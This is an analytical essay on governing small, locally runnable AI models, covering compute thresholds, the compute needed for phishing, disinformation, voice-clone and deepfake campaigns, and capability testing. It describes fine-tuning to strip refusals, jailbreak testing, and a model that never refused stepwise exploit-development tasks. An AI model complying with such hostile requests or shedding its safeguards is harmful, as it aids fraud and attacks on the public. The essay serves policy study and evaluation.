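# Ways to reduce the risks of small AI models, and where they fall short

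## Small AI models and why compute thresholds miss them

Small AI models are those that run on hardware an ordinary person can buy, such as a laptop, a phone, or a desktop computer with one gaming graphics card. There is no agreed size limit, but *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) counts every model with fewer than 30 billion parameters as "low-compute". This is a workable limit because one gaming card can hold a model of roughly that size. People use these models to write code, draft letters and search their own files without sending anything to a company. Someone who uses one to run a fraud has the same privacy, and no provider can see their requests or cut off their access.

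Government rules on AI risk mostly apply to the largest training runs, which are expensive and take place in a small number of very large data centres. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) uses the term "Big Compute" for the thinking behind this approach, which is that powerful models need enormous computing power, so regulators can track the danger by tracking computing power. Small models challenge the assumption that dangerous models can be found this way.

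### From data centre to gaming card

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. In training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computing. The computer loads the weights into memory and does one pass of arithmetic for each token it produces.

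Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and copy. The developer cannot recall those copies.

People can also change a model once they have the file. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a small set of examples, for instance to make it better at medical questions or write in a certain style. It can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

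Distillation is one of two other techniques that explain why small models are now so capable. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model learns to do much of what the large one can at a fraction of the cost. The leading laboratories see it as a commercial threat when outsiders distill their models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic lobbying the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

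Quantization shrinks a finished model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes (GB), which is more memory than any gaming card has. If the developer rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, each weight needs only 4 bits and the model takes up 15 GB. It then fits on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB, or its successor, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB.

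In practice, a graphics card's memory has to hold more than the model's parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes that a 4-bit model needs 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus about 2 GB for the software and 6.6 GB for the cache that stores the conversation so far, at a length of about 8,000 tokens. On those assumptions, the RTX 4090 can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters and the RTX 5090 one of about 40 billion. Long chains of reasoning increase the cache to around 15 GB at 20,000 tokens, which reduces the size of the largest model that fits.

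Developers now design models to fit these limits. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has 29.6 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from a larger model, Muse Spark, for home hardware. It fits on a 24 GB card because Meta chose an architecture with an unusually small cache, although by Epoch AI's calculation it would be slightly too large. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for the compressed version, lists a 16.8 GB file for 24 GB cards and a 19.7 GB file for 32 GB cards. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the smaller file reduces the model's performance by 1.0% and the larger one by 0.2%. Those are Meta's own measurements, and an average can hide a larger loss on a particular task, but they suggest that a fourfold saving in memory now reduces quality very little.

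### The compute threshold

A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to a model only if its training used more than a set amount of arithmetic. That amount is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The count is the total used in training, not the number per second.

Critics of compute thresholds sometimes underrate the case for them. Regulators want to know which models are dangerous, ideally before they exist, but cannot measure that directly in advance. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give six reasons for using training compute as a stand-in. Compute rises with a model's performance and so, roughly, with the harm the model could do. No one can train a model without it. It is an objective number, which a developer can estimate before training begins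 and an inspector can verify afterwards. Because training a leading model costs millions of dollars, a high threshold leaves universities, small firms and individual researchers alone.

That last reason is also why these rules don't cover small models. The people who wrote the rules wanted to spare anyone working with modest resources, so they deliberately exempted models that took modest resources to train.

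One worked case shows how wide the exemption is. Developers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen while the training program works out how to correct the weight. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

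The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the 8-billion-parameter model takes about a fourteenth of that. Its developer would have to train it on 208 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Even a model with 30 billion parameters, the upper end of what counts as small, would need 56 trillion.

This holds for models that people can download. The training compute figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last column applies the memory calculation above.

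| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU line | Fits on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 4.3% | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5.5% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 16% | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% | no |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | no |
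| GPT-4 (OpenAI, weights not public) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 210% | no |

Every open-weight model in the table is below the compute threshold, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which are far too large to run on a home computer. The rule therefore misses some large models as well as small ones.

Modifying a model after its release adds very little to its training compute. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on ten thousand examples of a thousand tokens each takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the same formula, less than a millionth of the compute used in its original training. Quantization requires almost no training. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, the formula gives only the compute for the small model's own training, although much of its ability comes from the large model's far larger training run.

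### Could the line simply move?

Training compute is a good guide to models' relative capabilities only when they come from about the same time, which limits how much a lower threshold would help. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gemma 2 9B scores 119.5. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.8, which is within the margin of error, though the original March version scores 126.0. Google trained Gemma 2 9B to a score similar to the June version's one year later, with about a fiftieth of GPT-4's training compute. That puts it far below the EU threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

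If the EU set a new threshold at 5 × 10²³ FLOP to cover small models, Gemma 2 9B would still fall below it. Meta's Llama 2-70B, from 2023, would be covered because its training took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, even though it scores only 113.1. Any threshold low enough to cover today's capable small models would also cover many older and weaker ones, along with the universities and small firms that the threshold was meant to spare.

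Such a line would also go out of date quickly. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 7.2 × 10²³ in about 32 months. The estimate's 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 5.3 to 13 months, so the 32 months could be anything from 20 to 49. Kembery also warns that progress in shrinking models may hit a limit that nobody has yet observed.

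Lawmakers have so far kept compute thresholds high. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's threshold has more force than it did a year ago. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act already applies in part, was amended in 2026, and takes full effect in 2028. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the part on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

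The Act does cover some small models. Its lower tier, for general-purpose models, begins at 10²³ FLOP according to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions. The 8-billion-parameter model is above that, so its provider may have some duties, mainly to document the model. The testing and risk-reduction duties apply only to the upper tier. The Commission can place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact match those of models already there, but it is unlikely to do this for a small model that trails the leaders by many months.

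*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the 10²⁵ threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Experts and EU governments had urged a change, arguing that the threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. A change that addressed this complaint would presumably raise the threshold and leave small models even further below it.

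Companies' voluntary rules can also leave out small models. Muse Glimmer falls outside the definition of "Frontier AI" in Meta's safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed its risks anyway, "as a matter of prudence".

Defenders of thresholds can reply that these objections mistake what thresholds are for. Pistillo and colleagues concede that training compute is an imprecise guide to harm and becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. They recommend treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating it. On this view, a threshold is meant to identify the models in which new and possibly dangerous abilities first appear, and it does so tolerably well. I think this defence is right but incomplete.

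The usefulness of a compute threshold depends on how long an ability stays confined to large models before it appears in models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

### How quickly small models catch up

Puri measured the trend with data from a public leaderboard of over 5,000 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Each model's score was its average on six benchmarks covering instruction following, general reasoning, mathematics, graduate-level science, multi-step puzzles and broad academic knowledge. For a given date and score, Puri ranked the models that beat the score by size and noted the size of the one a quarter of the way up from the smallest. By this measure, the size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in one year. The sizes needed for 30, 40, 45 and 50% also fell substantially, and the pattern held when Puri analysed each benchmark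 separately.

The direction of the trend is hardly in doubt, but "tenfold a year" is too precise a summary of it. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the figure covers an earlier year than the paper's date of January 2026 suggests. The best score on the leaderboard was 52%, which makes 35% a middling performance. Puri also acknowledges that many developers probably tune their models to the benchmarks, and a model can then score well without being of much use. The typical size can also drop without anyone building a better model, if hobbyists upload hundreds of variants of one good small model.

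Epoch AI estimates that the best models that fit on one gaming card, costing under $2,500, trail the best models anywhere by 6 to 12 months. The estimate is based on four measures, with data up to August 2025. The average lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025.

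A rough check with newer models gives a similar result. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, is small enough for an RTX 5090 and scores 85.7% on GPQA Diamond in Meta's comparison table. The frontier passed that score in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 scored 87%, so the lag is about nine months. One benchmark is weak evidence, especially when the best models have little room left to improve on it.

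Epoch AI separately estimates how far open-weight models of any size, most of which need a server, lag behind closed models. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, up slightly from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is clearly better. Requiring the open model to score higher raises the 2026 estimate to six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train on. In 2026, the lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

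The best open model that fits on a gaming card cannot be ahead of the best open model of any size. So if open models in general are 8 to 10 months behind on questions they have not seen, small ones are at least that far behind, and the lower end of the 6-to-12-month range looks too short. Epoch AI itself says the real-world lag for small models may be somewhat longer than its benchmarks show.

The adaptation window is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and reaching consumer hardware. On current evidence, it is probably about a year for general knowledge and reasoning. It is unclear whether the window is shrinking. Scores on LM Arena rose faster for small models than for leading ones (125 points a year against 80), but the gap between open and closed models of any size widened a little. The window may also be quite different for the skills that matter in an attack,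 which none of these benchmarks measures directly.

The public doesn't always know when this window has opened. Leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so a capability may exist for months before anyone outside the company knows to prepare for it. A compute threshold can help indirectly with small models here, because a duty to test and report on the largest models gives regulators early notice of what models running on a gaming card may be able to do a year or so later.

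## How much computing power harmful campaigns need

Compute thresholds apply to training, but someone who commits fraud with a downloaded model only has to run it. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes per token. Puri estimated what an attacker would need to reproduce four kinds of campaign with models under 30 billion parameters, and found that consumer hardware is enough for nearly all of them.

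### The simulation

Puri started from real cases because they provide a number of posts to work from. Nobody can say in advance how many posts it takes to do harm, and a million posts need a thousand times as much computing as a thousand.

| Campaign | Past case | What the models produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (fraudulent e-mails to chosen people) | Ubiquiti, a company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 e-mails | 15–30 days |
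| Disinformation | The Brexit botnet, 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate someone the victim knows | One spoken reply in a live call | 1–2 seconds |
| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images from photos of clothed people | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |

Puri split each campaign into text, image and audio tasks. The phone scam needs three models in turn: one transcribes what the victim says, one writes a reply, and one speaks it in the cloned voice. Puri ran open models for each task on Nvidia's V100, an older data-centre chip, and used a profiler, a program that counts the operations a chip performs and the data it moves to and from memory. Adding up the tasks and dividing by the time allowed gives the speed that the attacker's hardware must reach:

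required speed = (text + image + audio operations) ÷ time allowed

The same calculation also matters for memory traffic, because a chip has to reread the model's weights for each token. A chip that does the arithmetic fast enough can still read the weights too slowly.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, such as the length of a post, the size of the model and the resolution of an image. Puri therefore drew a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculated the computing power needed, and repeated this many times. Puri kept the middle 95% of the results and then extended that range tenfold in both directions. Raising the top of the range allows for work Puri had not counted, such as looking up victims online, and lowering the bottom allows for more efficient software.

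Even after this stretching, a large part of every campaign's range fits on one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. US export controls covered neither chip when Puri wrote. Ten V100s exceed every upper estimate, and Puri says they would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay. Since the upper estimates include a tenfold margin, a single V100 should roughly cover every campaign if that margin is removed.

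Even the largest botnet in the simulation needs little computing power. It writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each over 15 days, or 10 million tokens at about eight tokens a second. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold for training. The phone call is more demanding because the reply has to come within a second or two. At 16 bits per weight, a 30-billion-parameter model has to read 60 GB for each token, so generating a 30-token reply in one second requires reading 1,800 GB. Quantization to 4 bits would cut this to 450 GB. Puri measured the models at 16 bits, so the estimates are cautious.

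These figures cover only content generation. Puri assumes that the phisher already controls company e-mail accounts, and does not count the work of setting up 13,000 accounts or adapting a speech model to a particular voice. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit botnet happened before modern language models existed, so a lack of computing power did not stop either, and a small model would mainly save such attackers labour.

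### Ordinary work needs as much

To test whether rules could be set at a much lower level of computing power, Puri estimated the computing needs of five ordinary workloads and concluded that each one needs more than any of the simulated campaigns. The table below compares those estimates with figures for the two text campaigns, which were calculated from Puri's inputs at two operations per parameter per token, without the tenfold margins. One TFLOP is a trillion operations.

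| Task | TFLOP |
|---|---|
| Training an advertising recommendation system once | 10⁶–10⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10⁵–10⁶ |
| **Spear-phishing campaign** | 10³–7.5 × 10⁵ |
| **Disinformation botnet** | 10⁴–6 × 10⁵ |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10⁴–10⁵ |
| Screening e-mail for a 1,000-person organisation, 8 hours | 10²–10³ |
| Transcribing calls at a 20-seat call centre, 8 hours | 10–10² |

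Puri's conclusion is too strong because the estimates for call transcription and e-mail screening are both below the botnet's range. The e-mail estimate also contains a multiplication error. If 1,000 employees have 100 e-mails each, at 100 tokens per e-mail, the total is 10 million tokens, but Puri gives 800,000. The corrected estimate is about 10⁴ TFLOP, level with the bottom of the botnet's range.

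The objection to a lower threshold still holds after these corrections, because it depends only on some legitimate and harmful work using similar amounts of computing power. A firm that screens its e-mail for a day may use as much as someone running a two-week disinformation campaign, and a regulator who saw only the amount could not tell them apart.

Supporters of regulating AI through computing power accept this limit. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) recommend excluding consumer-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind. Controls on these chips therefore leave almost everyone unaffected. Extending the controls to laptops and gaming cards would affect many more people, and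 Sastry and colleagues doubt that this could reliably cover the hardware that runs small models.

### Whether small models are good enough

Puri assumes in the simulation that models under 30 billion parameters can do these jobs well enough, but concedes that this is not fully proven. Experiments with human subjects give this assumption some support, though how much varies with the task.

There is good evidence that small models can match large ones at writing short persuasive messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 25,982 US adults for their views on a policy issue. Some first read a message of 150 to 250 words, written by a person or by one of 24 language models, while a control group read nothing. Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.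 Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was about as persuasive as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading models of the time, and about as persuasive as the human writers. One likely reason is that a message mainly has to be coherent, stay on topic and argue for the intended side, which small models can already do. Puri describes small models as more persuasive than "a human control group", but that group read no message, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

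Conversation is harder for small models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments in which models discussed politics with them. Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, shifted opinion by about 6 points. This rose to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o, which an attacker could not run on a gaming card. Larger models also kept some advantage when models of different sizes received the same further training, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training adding 1.8 points.

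The evidence on phishing is indirect. Puri cites an experiment in which Claude 3.5 wrote phishing e-mails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri adds that several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena. But Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and a model that ranks highly there will not necessarily be good at deceiving an employee.

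Puri reports that people spot about 60% of fake faces and voices, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for faces comes from *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022), in which 280 people saw a mix of real photographs and images from StyleGAN2, a generator with under a billion parameters. They judged 62% of the images correctly, but accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85%. Their confidence was high and unrelated to whether they were right.

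*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 524 people could detect images from five generators, including StyleGAN2 (released in 2020), a locally run copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and GPT-5. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but images from the more advanced ones were not always harder to detect. An attacker who needs a plausible profile picture may therefore gain little from using a leading model.

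The 60% figure for voices is less representative. In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) played clips from three collections of real and fake speech to over 1,200 people, who were right 73% of the time. Puri's figure comes from WaveFake, the hardest collection, where listeners identified 62% of the fakes. They identified 76% in a collection of cloned celebrity voices, which is closer to a scam call from a familiar person. However, all three collections are several years old. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* reports that listeners still recognise about 71% of fake clips, much as in 2021, but now recognise only 64% of real ones. Fakes from commercial systems and from systems based on language models fooled them most often.

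Laboratory results probably overstate how well people would spot fakes in practice, because participants knew that some of the images or clips were fake. A parent who answers the phone and hears their child's frightened voice has no such warning. But fooling someone isn't enough for a fraud to succeed, because the victim still has to send the money.

### Evidence from real attacks

Puri also cites counts of actual incidents, which are much weaker evidence. SlashNext, a security company, reported a 1,265% rise in phishing between October 2022 and September 2023. Generative AI spread during the same period, but that does not show that AI, let alone small models, wrote the messages. McAfee, another security company, found that 25% of the US adults it surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Many respondents can know the same victim, and people who receive a scam call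 may not know whether the voice was cloned. In an appendix, Puri describes this result as fraud "affecting ∼25% of Americans", which the survey does not support. Both companies sell protection against the threats they count.

Reports of attacks rarely identify the model used, as Puri acknowledges. One exception is DeepNude, a variant of pix2pix, an image model light enough to run on ordinary hardware. People downloaded DeepNude over 95,000 times in its first week, and copies kept circulating after the original repository closed. This is good evidence that a small model can cause harm at scale, although it concerns one kind of image and dates from 2019.

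It is hard to tell how often criminals use small language models or voice models today. A model running offline leaves no record with a provider, so investigators may never learn which one an attacker used, and a low count of known cases would not show that such use is rare. OpenAI has closed accounts that used its models for cyberattacks, which gives attackers a reason to switch to models they can run themselves, but we don't know how many have done so.

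### The case for watching large developers

Regulators may be right to concentrate on large models even if small ones are good enough for fraud. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time, which also benefits the developers with the largest budgets.

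If a large developer is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability, it will probably have moved on to a more capable and possibly more dangerous model by the time a smaller company can match the first one. Individuals will catch up even later. At any given time, the worst capabilities should therefore be held by a few companies that governments can identify and inspect. Heim and Pilz conclude in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that oversight of these companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

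The argument has two weak points, both of which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. First, their analysis assumes that people can use only models they have trained themselves, but anyone can download an open-weight model without paying to train it. The second is what they call a performance ceiling, the point beyond which a better model is no more useful for the task. Leaders who reach it lose their advantage as everyone else catches up.

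Short persuasive messages may be close to such a ceiling. Extrapolating from their single-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues expect a model with 30 trillion parameters to be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. The results on fake faces suggest something similar. For tasks like these, overseeing the largest developers offers little protection once small models are good enough. Such oversight makes more sense for hacking or designing pathogens, where a more capable model could do much more damage.

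Computing power also still limits harms that grow with scale. Puri accepts this for mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones. The limit is looser for political persuasion. Suppose someone held a seven-turn conversation with each of a million people, using an 8-billion-parameter model that drafts 12 replies of 200 tokens at every turn. The drafting would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 450 times as much as the largest simulated botnet used. Ten chips that each sustained 10 trillion operations a second would still finish in about a month. Finding a million people willing to have the conversation would probably be harder, since the participants in the experiments were paid.

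Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that export controls and similar tools can contain AI for a time but may not do so permanently. Sytsma sees the long-run task as controlling the things people need to cause harm with models. For the campaigns that Puri simulated, those would include stolen e-mail accounts, fake profiles and bank transfers, which the estimates of computing power don't cover.

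Some specialised models are an exception to the claim that large developers encounter dangers first. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures better than any human expert could, using less than 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and Sastry and colleagues warn that later biological models could help someone identify new pathogens. President Biden's executive order tried to account for such models by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for those trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even that, so regulators would have to test such a model directly to learn what it can do.

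## Testing what a small model can do

Capability-based regulation would apply rules to a model based on its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, whatever its size or training compute. A regulator would first choose a harm, such as help with making a biological weapon. Specialists would build a safe substitute test, because nobody can let a model attempt the real thing. The regulator would then set the score that counts as dangerous and decide what happens when a model reaches it. Puri suggests closer review, restrictions on access, or both.

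Some companies already set such levels for themselves. Under OpenAI's internal policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. Turning that definition into a test score is difficult, and most disagreements about capability testing come from that difficulty.

*Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) recommends combining compute thresholds with capability tests, and judging each model against the best ones of its time so that the rule doesn't go out of date. Judging small models this way would work badly, because they trail the best models by about a year and would stay below the rising threshold even after they could do serious damage. A fixed threshold tied to a particular harm suits them better. The paper also points to harms that no capability test would catch, because the danger comes from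 how officials use the system. The Dutch tax agency used a simple risk-profiling algorithm to look for benefits fraud, and it wrongly flagged minority and low-income families, with ruinous results.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

A US government evaluation from July 2026 shows how testing works in practice, although the model it tested has far more than 30 billion parameters and needs data-centre chips. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model, GLM-5.2, with open weights on 16 June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, completed its assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the weights became public.

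According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. They reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests to check that they had set the model up properly. They then compared the model with leading American models and other Chinese open-weight models on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

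Two of the tests measured hacking. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. CTF-Archive has 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. PortBench, a software test whose tasks CAISI keeps private, has a model rewrite programs in another programming language. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

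| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

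To combine tests of different difficulty, CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI scales its chart so that a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it has ten-to-one odds of succeeding, or about a 91% chance.

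On this scale, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below Opus 4.6 on a CAISI software test that Z.ai could not have trained on.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

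This covers only the first half of capability-based regulation. CAISI chose harms and tested for them, but its assessment sets no level at which a model would be too dangerous and attaches no consequence to any score. The method would transfer easily to a small model, which would cost less to test because it is cheaper to run.

### Testing the worst case

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals intact, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The company behind a closed model decides which version people use, so it makes sense to test that version. But an attacker can use any version of an open-weight model, including one they have retrained.

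OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testers should try the changes a malicious user could feasibly make to the model, including fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that testers should assess the worst case, but adds that nobody yet knows how to do this rigorously.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to be more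 capable in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The biology results show that testing the released version can be misleading. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3, then a leading OpenAI model, on all of OpenAI's own biology tests except one, where it scored a point higher. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level.

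Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which a little extra training on hacking did not fix. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released it.

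The study covered only gpt-oss-120b, which is too large for a gaming card. The smaller gpt-oss-20b fits on one and is less capable, so the results should be a rough upper limit on what it can do.

OpenAI also based its decision partly on the fact that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning is risky, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still take open models to a dangerous level.

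### What developers of small models tested in 2026

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) looked at the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Only the gpt-oss report described tests of a deliberately modified model. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

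Reports on small models from 2026 are uneven. Google's Gemma 4 family ranges from a model small enough to run on a phone to one with 30.7 billion parameters. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) found that models of every size produced few violations of Google's content policies when tested without safety filters, but its safety section reports no test of a model fine-tuned for harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model's download page, says that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as the company's proprietary Gemini models. But users can retrain Gemma on their own computers, which they cannot do with Gemini, so the same evaluations may not be adequate for Gemma.

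Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter programming model. It is slightly over the limit for a small model but can run on an RTX 5090 when quantized. The model solved 10 of 40 challenges in Cybench, a public hacking test, while three much larger open models solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that releasing the model would add little to existing risks.

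Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it plans to include it in future. The assumption is a weak reason for leaving it out, because a non-expert can use a model that someone else has fine-tuned. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned and shared thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

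A Swiss public project checked for a wider range of harms than Meta did. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the manual tests the project ran before releasing models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The tests covered topics including chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, disinformation and harmful health advice. The project also published copies of the models from each stage of training, so outside testers can compare the final versions with earlier ones.

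### Why a low score may not mean a safe model

Tests go out of date as models improve. Every model in the results table of CAISI's assessment scored at least 95% on the three mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish between the models. CAISI now lists Cybench as a "historical" benchmark, two months after the date on Meta's report. A test can also be too hard. When every model scores zero on a simulated network, testers can't tell which is close to succeeding. Meta partly avoided this by counting intermediate steps, and found that the models completed 41% to 54% of them on average.

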